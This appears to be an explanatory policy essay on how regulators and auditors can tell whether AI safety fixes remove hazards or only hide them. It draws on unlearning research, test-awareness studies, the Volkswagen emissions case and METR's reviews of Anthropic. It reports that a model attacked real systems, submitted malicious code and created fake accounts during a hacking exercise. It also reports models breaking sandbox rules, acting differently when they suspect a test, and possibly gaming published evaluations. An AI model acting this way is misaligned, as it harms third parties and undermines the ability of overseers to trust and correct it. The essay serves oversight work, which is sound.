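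Ziosi and colleagues noted that filtering training data seems to work for complex science but not for toxicity. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is because scientific knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of the documents, whereas a model needs no special knowledge to be abusive or to go along with a harmful request. In other researchers' experiments, models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to push into bad behaviour, perhaps because they had never learned to recognise it.

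That is discouraging for efforts to prevent abusive images, although these experiments covered only text. To undress someone in a photograph, a model may need only the ordinary abilities to draw bodies and keep a face recognisable. Removing abusive pictures from its training data might therefore not be enough, and a developer might have to remove all nudity.

The filtered models were also small, and none had the extra training that turns a model into a chatbot. O'Brien and colleagues say that 10,000 steps is not very many in absolute terms. They think an attacker would find it harder to collect good material, since the biology questions and documents they used belong to a collection that cost over $200,000 to make. For a regulator, the main drawback is that a company with a model already released would have to train a new one.

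### When a model gives the right answer and does the wrong thing

Much safety testing consists of asking a model questions, but companies increasingly use models as agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. A model can behave safely in one setting and unsafely in the other.

After testing, Anthropic rated Claude Mythos 5 ahead of most earlier Claude models on alignment, meaning how reliably a model acts as intended, but noted that it sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, gave it a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had left internet access on, and the usual cybersecurity filters were off.

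In 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

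In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then rebuilt the exercise as a simulation to see what had gone wrong. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5.

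An auditor who only asked questions would have recorded the right answers and missed the attacks. After an order, a company could make the same mistake by training a model on conversations until its replies improve and never checking what it does as an agent. The investigation doesn't show how often models behave this way, because a hacking exercise involves attacking things, unlike most office work.

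### The "Alignment Backfire" simulations

*Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (Fukui, 2026) makes the broader claim that safety measures can produce the appearance of safety while making the underlying behaviour worse. Fukui, a psychiatrist who treats sex offenders, had seen patients learn to express remorse fluently without changing what they did, and looked for something similar in AI. The evidence comes from 1,584 simulations of AI agents interacting in groups, some under instructions to behave ethically.

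The first set of simulations used groups of ten agents. In English, giving more of the agents ethical instructions reduced an index of unhealthy group behaviour by about 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect. In Japanese, it raised the index by about 0.8 standard deviations, which Fukui calls "alignment backfire". A larger set of simulations covered 16 languages. The instructions helped in eight of them, had no effect in some of the others, and made things worse in the rest.

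Another set compared models from three families. The instructions helped in English with all three, but whether they backfired in Japanese depended on the model. The backfire may therefore have more to do with how one model handles Japanese than with safety measures in general.

These simulations are weak evidence about safety training, because "alignment" meant instructions in the agents' prompts and the weights never changed. The index measures how simulated agents treat one another, so a high score doesn't show that a user would come to harm. Fukui compares the effect to risk homeostasis, but there is no obvious reason why a model would have a target level of risk.

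The experiment does give regulators a reason to test a fix in every language people use the product in. If a safeguard works in English but fails in Japanese, officials who test only in English will see an improvement while Japanese speakers remain exposed to the hazard.

### Test awareness

All these experiments assume that a model behaves in a test as it would in use. That assumption is getting weaker because the newest models often recognise when they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator who declined to give a verdict on a leading model because it mentioned being tested so often that the results were unreliable. Penalising visible signs of misconduct during training can make this problem worse by teaching a model to hide them.

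Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos 5.2, published in November 2026, show the difficulty. The company placed the model in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) and counted how often it used files or passwords from outside. Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5 and 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5. But Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

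UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that in 96% of cases, an early version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test. This may not have changed its behaviour in all of those cases, because a model can suspect a test and still act as it would have otherwise.

Anthropic has a measure that comes closer to that. Its researchers examined the models' internal activity for signs that test awareness had shaped a choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that they found such signs in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the models' behaviour, or even in which direction.

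The sandbox result may mean that Anthropic's training worked. Opus 5.5 did almost as well as Mythos 5.2 with less test awareness, so awareness can't easily explain the low rate in both. The increase in awareness also looks too small to explain the drop in violations. If awareness prevented every violation and affected 35% of Mythos 5's scenarios, the figure for Mythos 5.1, an increase to 43% would have reduced violations only from 39% to about 34%.

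On the other reading, part of the improvement is specific to tests. The model may have learned to behave well in settings that resemble its training and evaluations, and less well elsewhere. Suppose again that it never breaks the rules when it suspects a test. All the violations then come from the remaining scenarios:

Violation rate without suspicion = overall violation rate ÷ share of scenarios without suspicion

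| Share of scenarios with suspicion | Highest violation rate the 3.1% result allows in the rest |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.1% |
| 43% | 5.4% |
| 96% | 77.5% |

These are upper limits under an extreme assumption, and the 43% and 96% don't come from the same tests as the 3.1%. The true rate is probably far below 77.5%. But if a model suspects a test nearly every time, we can learn very little from a good average about how it behaves in the few cases where it doesn't.

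A model that suspects it is being tested can also behave worse than it would in use. Mythos 5 attacked real people while reasoning that they were simulated, and it might have held back if it had known they were real. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of a fault, partly because some models also say they are in a simulation during real use.

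XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI, the two organisations closest to the July incident, disagree over whether newer models behaved better because of their training or because they recognised the evaluation. UK AISI had faced the same problem in an earlier test of whether models would continue sabotage that was already under way. Claude Mythos Preview did so 7% of the time and Opus 4.7 never did, but UK AISI urged caution about the results, partly because of test awareness.

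More realistic tests should help. UK AISI built a tool that imitates the working environment of a coding agent inside an AI company. In it, models considered the possibility of a test much less often than in the standard version. The evidence so far for a real improvement in Mythos 5.2 seems somewhat stronger, at least in situations like those Anthropic tested, but it doesn't show that the tendency to break out is gone.

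### When suppression is enough

Whether an ability is gone may not matter to a regulator, as long as almost nobody can bring it back. Someone who uses a model through a company's website can't retrain it, and most users wouldn't know how. Deeb and Roger accept that safety doesn't strictly require removing information, and that making it hard enough to reach may suffice.

In an invented example, 1,000 people a month ask an image app for abusive pictures, and 20 of them get around its safeguards. Suppression stops 98% of them, which is nearly as good as removal and may cost far less. If the 1,000 wanted help with a biological weapon instead, the 20 who got through could still cause a catastrophe. This is why Anthropic accepts filters that block some harmless work in biology and cybersecurity. When it released Fable 5.1, it had found no evidence of a bypass that it would class as critically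 severe.

This reply is much weaker for models whose weights anyone can download. The developer can't withdraw copies that people already have, and one skilled person who restores an ability can pass the altered model to thousands who couldn't have restored it themselves.

Suppressing a hazard takes more upkeep than removing it, even when the model stays on a company's own computers. In experiments by O'Brien and colleagues, ordinary retraining on harmless text undid a safeguard. A company that updates its model for an unrelated reason might therefore restore a hazard by accident, months after a regulator has closed the case. Deeb and Roger add that developers tend to overestimate how well their models resist attempts to get around safeguards, so a claim that few users could get around them needs separate evidence.

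### What removal would look like

The clearest evidence on whether safety training removed dangerous knowledge would come from comparing the model with one that never had it. Researchers would retrain each model on some of the material and test it on the rest, as Deeb and Roger did. The scores below are invented.

| Model | Score before retraining | Score after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 75% | 76% |
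| Fixed, with the knowledge hidden | 27% | 70% |
| Fixed, with the knowledge gone | 27% | 31% |
| Never learned it | 26% | 31% |

The two fixed models look identical until they are retrained, so a regulator using an ordinary test would pass both. If the hazard had been removed, the fixed model would relearn it no faster than a model that had never learned it. Deeb and Roger ran this kind of check with their invented birthdays, and a model that had never seen them reached only 31.2%. Building a comparison model for a leading model would be very expensive, though a smaller model trained on filtered data might serve as a rough substitute. One failed attempt to recover the hazard wouldn't prove that it was gone, since a better method might succeed.

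Researchers can't test for a tendency such as breaking out of a sandbox by having the model relearn a list of facts, so they have to look at what it does when it doesn't suspect a test. Hua and colleagues, cited in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found that altering a model's internal activity can weaken its test awareness and make it act more as it would in use. Researchers could try this on Mythos 5.2 in the same sandbox. If violations stayed near 3%, including in other languages and unfamiliar kinds of work, that would be good evidence that training had removed most of the tendency. A rise back towards 39% would mean that training had mostly taught the model how to behave in a test.

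## How an auditor can tell a removed hazard from a hidden one

Retraining a model can reveal an ability that is still in its weights, but it can't show whether fewer people are being harmed. To find that out, an auditor has to measure the harm before and after the fix, including in places the company would not have chosen. Car regulators learned this from Volkswagen, whose diesel cars passed an official test for years while polluting heavily on the road.

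### How Volkswagen's cars passed their test

Volkswagen began selling the diesel cars in the United States in 2008. Diesel engines emit nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog. US rules limited these emissions to 0.07 grams per mile. Regulators relied on a laboratory test in which the car's drive wheels turned on rollers while a driver followed a published schedule of speeds.

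The engine software detected tests from signals such as steering wheel position, speed and air pressure. For instance, a car on rollers speeds up and slows down without anyone steering it. The software ran the pollution controls at full strength during a test and turned them down on the road, which reduced wear on the exhaust system.

In 2013 a West Virginia University team, funded by the International Council on Clean Transportation, put portable instruments in three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads, mostly in California. Two of the cars, a Volkswagen Jetta and a Volkswagen Passat, passed emissions tests in a California government laboratory. On the road, the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit and the Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed at or below the limit, so road driving alone couldn't explain the Volkswagens' results.

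The team published its results in 2014, and California's regulators asked Volkswagen to explain them. That December, the company began recalling about 500,000 US cars for a software update that it said would solve the problem. Regulators tested updated cars the following May and found emissions somewhat lower but still far above the limit. If they had only counted updated cars, they would have recorded steady progress. Volkswagen later admitted in a criminal case that it had also used software updates to make cars already on the road better at recognising a test, by checking the angle of the steering wheel.

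Volkswagen admitted in September 2015 what the software did, after US regulators refused to approve its next diesel models. About 11 million cars worldwide had it.

The EU had started work on a road test before the scandal, and began requiring one for new models in September 2017. Someone drives the car through ordinary traffic with instruments attached. The EU first allowed 168 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre, 2.1 times the laboratory limit of 80, and has since tightened the allowance. Traffic and weather vary, so software can't match the trip to a known schedule. But manufacturers still know which temperatures and speeds count, and could design a car that is clean only within that range.

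### Eight steps for auditing a fix

An auditor can check an AI fix in much the same way, by measuring what happens in ordinary use. "No effect" in the table means the fix did nothing, even if harm fell for other reasons.

| Step | Failure it helps to detect | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Write down where the hazard could go | Displacement | A few days of expert time |
| 2. List every access point and affected group | Displacement | Days or weeks, and many more tests later |
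| 3. Take a baseline | No effect, displacement | Weeks of counting, which may delay the fix |
| 4. Measure harm, not installation | Concealment, no effect | Human reviewers and privacy safeguards |
| 5. Compare with a product or place that got no fix | No effect | Data from a second company or region |
| 6. Test unannounced and in realistic use | Concealment, no effect | Test accounts, skilled testers, legal permission |
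| 7. Repeat months later | Compensation, fixes that wear off | Most of the audit again |
| 8. Look for incidents outside the company's records | Concealment, displacement | Slow work with hospitals, schools and police |

In the invented image app, again, a filter reduced logged cases of abuse from 100 a month to 20. Before the filter goes in, the auditor might write down that abuse could move to private chats, the company's website, rival apps or pictures of men. Each prediction needs a number, such as "at least 20 of the missing 80 cases will turn up on four named websites within three months." If they don't, the auditor can't claim that the harm must have gone somewhere less visible. The auditor should give this list to the regulator but not to the company, which might otherwise clean up only the places on it.

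Someone other than the company should also draw up the list of access points, since X left Grok out of its own risk reports. Five access points, three languages and pictures of either men or women make 30 combinations, so running 300 tests on each would take 9,000. An auditor could run a few tests on every combination, then run more on those with the most users or the worst possible harm.

Baselines are in one way easier for AI than for wires or pipes, because the company can keep a copy of the old model and its filters, and the auditor can later give the old and new versions the same requests. This comparison shows how the product has changed, but not how many people it harmed. To measure harm, the regulator should order the company to preserve its logs before it changes anything, and should start counting cases on rival products at once. In an emergency, a week of counting is much better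 than none, and nobody should delay fixing a dangerous product for three months to get a better baseline.

Installation is easy to measure, but regulators couldn't use it to determine whether Tesla's Autopilot recall had worked. Even a safeguard that a company has installed and believes in can fail without the company noticing. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), on the blog ai.rud.is, points out that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous content.

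An auditor can estimate how much harm a filter misses by reading a random sample of what it lets through. Suppose users have 100,000 conversations in a month and the filter flags 1,000. Reviewers read 2,000 of the other 99,000 and find 4 that are abusive. That rate, 0.2%, suggests about 200 missed cases in total, none of which would appear in a log of flagged conversations. Because the estimate rests on only 4 cases, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 50 to 500. Reading private conversations intrudes on users' privacy, so the reviewers should see no names and as little else as possible.

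Comparing the fixed product with a similar unfixed one shows how much of the fall would have happened anyway. Suppose a similar app without the filter also had 100 cases a month and fell to 70 because the craze was fading. The filtered app would probably have fallen to 70 too, so the filter prevented about 50 cases, not 80. But if 15 of the other app's 70 cases came from users who had left the filtered one, the fading craze alone would have brought it down to 55. The filter then lowered the filtered app's count by only 35, and 15 of those cases moved to the other app. A comparison is therefore most useful when users of the fixed product can't easily switch to the unfixed one.

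Unannounced testing means buying accounts and making requests as ordinary customers do, including over long conversations. For agents, it means giving them real work. In many countries, making child abuse images is a crime even for a test, so an auditor needs legal permission first.

Repeating the test matters because users take time to relax their guard or find a way around a filter, and because later training can accidentally undo a safeguard. It makes sense to choose a date the company doesn't know, and to test again after any major update. The auditor should ask for figures on total harm as well as harm per user.

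The last step addresses what a company's own search can miss. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and reported three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed some records, including evidence of a fourth incident, which staff found in August while gathering material for an outside evaluator. The company then scanned about 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other incidents as serious.

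Anthropic was searching for this kind of incident, apparently in good faith, but only an outside request exposed the gap. Some harm never reaches a company's records. A school, for example, may know that pupils have shared a fake nude picture of a classmate long before any AI company does. Reports from schools, helplines and hospitals are better evidence that harm continues than of how much there is, because these institutions often can't say which tool someone used, and reports may rise just because the subject is in the news.

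### How much a set of tests can show

Reuters' reporters got sexualised images from Grok in 45 of 55 attempts in their first round and 29 of 43 in the second. That looks like an improvement of 14 percentage points. To see how much of it could be luck, an auditor can work out a rough 95% interval:

Difference = 81.8% − 67.4% = 14.4 points

Standard error = √(0.818 × 0.182 ÷ 55 + 0.674 × 0.326 ÷ 43) = 8.8 points

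Interval = 14.4 ± 1.96 × 8.8 = about −3 to 32 points

The tests don't establish that Grok became safer between the rounds, since it may have become much safer or very slightly worse. If the true difference was 14 points, the reporters would have needed about 140 prompts per round for a four-in-five chance of detecting it.

The real uncertainty is larger than the formula gives, because nine reporters wrote the prompts and one person's prompts tend to resemble each other. The prompts also weren't a random sample of what Grok's users ask for, so neither 82% nor 67% estimates how often Grok complied with abusive requests in general. The results are still strong evidence that the safeguards often failed, which a handful of successful attempts can show.

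Showing that a product is safe takes far more tests. Suppose an auditor makes 300 independent requests and the filter stops every one. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so a perfect score is still compatible with a failure rate near 1%. When no test fails, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests.

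| Tests with no failures | Highest failure rate still plausible | Failures in a million similar uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

The tests also have to be independent. If the auditor takes 10 requests and words each one 30 ways, we might learn little more from the 300 results than from 10, and the upper limit on the failure rate after 10 tests with no failures is about 26%. For hazards such as help with a biological weapon, where even ten failures in a million could be disastrous, nobody can establish safety by counting successes. Auditors would do better to hire skilled people to attack the safeguard, and to ask what happens when it fails.

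### Why a good test result may not carry over to use

These calculations assume that the tests resemble what users do. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) argues that regulators have no good reason to assume this for modern AI. Regulators can crash a car at 50 kilometres an hour and infer how it will do at 30, because the laws of physics imply that a slower crash involves less force. Nobody has a comparable theory for predicting how a language model will respond to a new request.

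Their example is a talking toy that must refuse dangerous requests from children. A regulator writes a test that mixes dangerous requests, such as a child asking for help to build a bomb, with harmless questions about tents and chocolate cake. By chance, every dangerous request contains the word "help" and no harmless one does. A model could get full marks by refusing whenever that word appears, and then answer a child who says "provide instructions for building a bomb". A larger test would remove this particular coincidence but could contain others that no one has spotted.

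The contrast with cars is a little too simple. Some of the airbags that killed children did so in low-speed crashes, which someone relying on a simple theory of force would have expected to be safer. An auditor can also predict an AI system's behaviour without understanding its cause. Results from a random sample of last month's real requests are a fair guide to next month's, as long as users keep asking for the same sorts of things. This works tolerably for ordinary mistakes but badly for abuse, because people change their requests as soon as a filter blocks them.

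Stanovsky and colleagues conclude that a person should approve any high-risk decision a deep-learning model makes. Green found that people oversee algorithms poorly, so that safeguard would need an audit too.

### What METR found at Anthropic

The most detailed public examples of outside review concern Anthropic. In August 2026, the company published its *Risk Report* on the risks of its own models, including the risk of a catastrophe caused by a misaligned model. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would be somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment existed. The company lists as one of the report's limitations that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

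METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, published a review of this case in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed, as a best guess, that the risk had been low in July, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and much less on safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

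A "low" risk rating is less reassuring when it depends on the model not being capable enough to cause a catastrophe. A more capable model with the same faults and safeguards may not be safe.

Jurkovic and colleagues relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

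METR had much more access for its next review, which dealt with the risks of using AI to automate AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The two reviews covered different risks, so better access may not explain the sharper finding.

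Readers can't check most of the reasoning behind it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could still share its main conclusions and describe the redacted material in general terms.

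Such reviews can still change what a company publishes. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report and found that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

### Access and independence

An auditor who sees only what the company chooses to send can check whether the company's argument is consistent, but not whether the company left something out. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) notes that AI companies largely verify safety themselves or hire evaluators to test finished products. Aviation software makers, by contrast, must keep records throughout development that authorities can audit. The paper also cites research describing a "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge in Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, despite formal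 compliance. An outside auditor with a fixed list of documents to inspect is unlikely to find such omissions.

Anthropic's newer arrangement goes much further. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR would get roughly the access an employee has, including company laptops and internal tools. Anthropic can't veto what the team publishes. It can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks they are justified. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was a pilot assessment of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally.

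SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges thinks METR would probably have to step aside under the rules for financial auditors.

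The point about access is the strongest of these. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the inspectors that regulators place inside large banks, but a bank can't dismiss its inspectors. Social ties are a reason for caution, though METR has published findings that must have been unwelcome to Anthropic. It may also be hard to find people who understand these models well and have no friends who build them.

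Money creates a similar problem, because an auditor who reports bad news may lose the client. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside the company, and that Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. With a pooled fund, every AI company would pay a fee and someone else would choose the auditor, which would remove that risk.

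An auditor could also be someone who loses money when something goes wrong, such as an insurer. An insurer that covers an AI company has a reason to check its safeguards closely, and can charge more or refuse cover if they are poor. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes cases where insurers enforced safety codes and paid for safety research, and others where they encouraged clients to comply only superficially or hide information. Insurance can also make a company less careful, because someone else will pay for the damage. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, thinks insurers could do much good here but probably won't unless the government designs a mandate for it.

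### What the law requires

Current law leaves much of this to the companies. Under the EU AI Act, most providers of high-risk systems will assess their own compliance. For general-purpose models, however, the European Commission has been able to enforce the rules since August 2026. It can run its own evaluations, appoint independent experts and demand access to a model. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to have an independent audit every year, but the platform hires and pays the auditor.

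California's SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but doesn't require them to use any. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, companies have pledged to work with external auditors or evaluators. Congress might replace some state rules. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) criticises a leaked draft bill from Anthropic that would override significant parts of state law, and doubts it would be better than no bill.

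Companies that skip a sensible audit may still be held liable in court. Kierans and colleagues point to a US case from 1932 about a tugboat that had no working radio receiver. Few tugs carried one at the time, but the court held that common practice was no defence when a reasonable precaution was cheap compared with the cargo at risk. By that logic, a court could rule against an AI company that never tested a fix it had told a regulator was working. Such a ruling would come after the harm, and only if somebody sued.

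### Cost, secrecy and fixes tuned to the audit

Doing all eight steps in full would be too expensive for many small companies, and not every case needs it. An app with 5,000 users and a minor fault might need only a list of access points, a preserved copy of the old version and a day of unannounced testing. The regulator could pay for counts on rival products, which no single company has a reason to fund, and use them in many cases. Good audits can also be cheap. The road tests that exposed Volkswagen cost well under $100,000, and the company has since paid more than $30 billion in fines, repairs and compensation, though most audits won't uncover anything on that scale.

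Auditors can't publish everything they see, because some of it would help people build weapons or get around a filter, and some is private or commercially valuable. Anthropic therefore wants outsiders to see the evidence and publish their reasoned conclusions. Cotra (2026) replies in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody can develop safety standards from opaque judgement. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, so it is premature to talk of "auditing" companies against a standard.

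Cotra's point applies most strongly to that kind of risk, where experts disagree about what to measure, and less to abusive images or crashes, which people can count. Even for the harder risks, an auditor can usually publish how many tests it ran, at which access points, how many failed and what it was not allowed to see, while withholding the prompts that worked. A rule could specify those items in advance, so that the company can't choose what to disclose after seeing the results.

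Companies will also learn what auditors look for and may fix only that, even without intending to. Cotra notes that it is hard to tell whether training has just taught models to game the tests that companies report. Auditors can check for this by keeping some tests private. If a model fails 2% of the published tests and 15% of equally difficult private ones, the company has probably tuned it to the published set.

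Secret tests don't stay secret for long when the model runs on the company's own computers, because the company has a record of every request. It could search its logs for the auditor's questions and train the model on them before the next visit. An auditor can write new questions each time, which takes more work, or test a sealed copy of the model that the company can't monitor. But a sealed copy shows how the model behaves without the filters and accounts that surround it in use, so the auditor would still have to test the live product as a customer.
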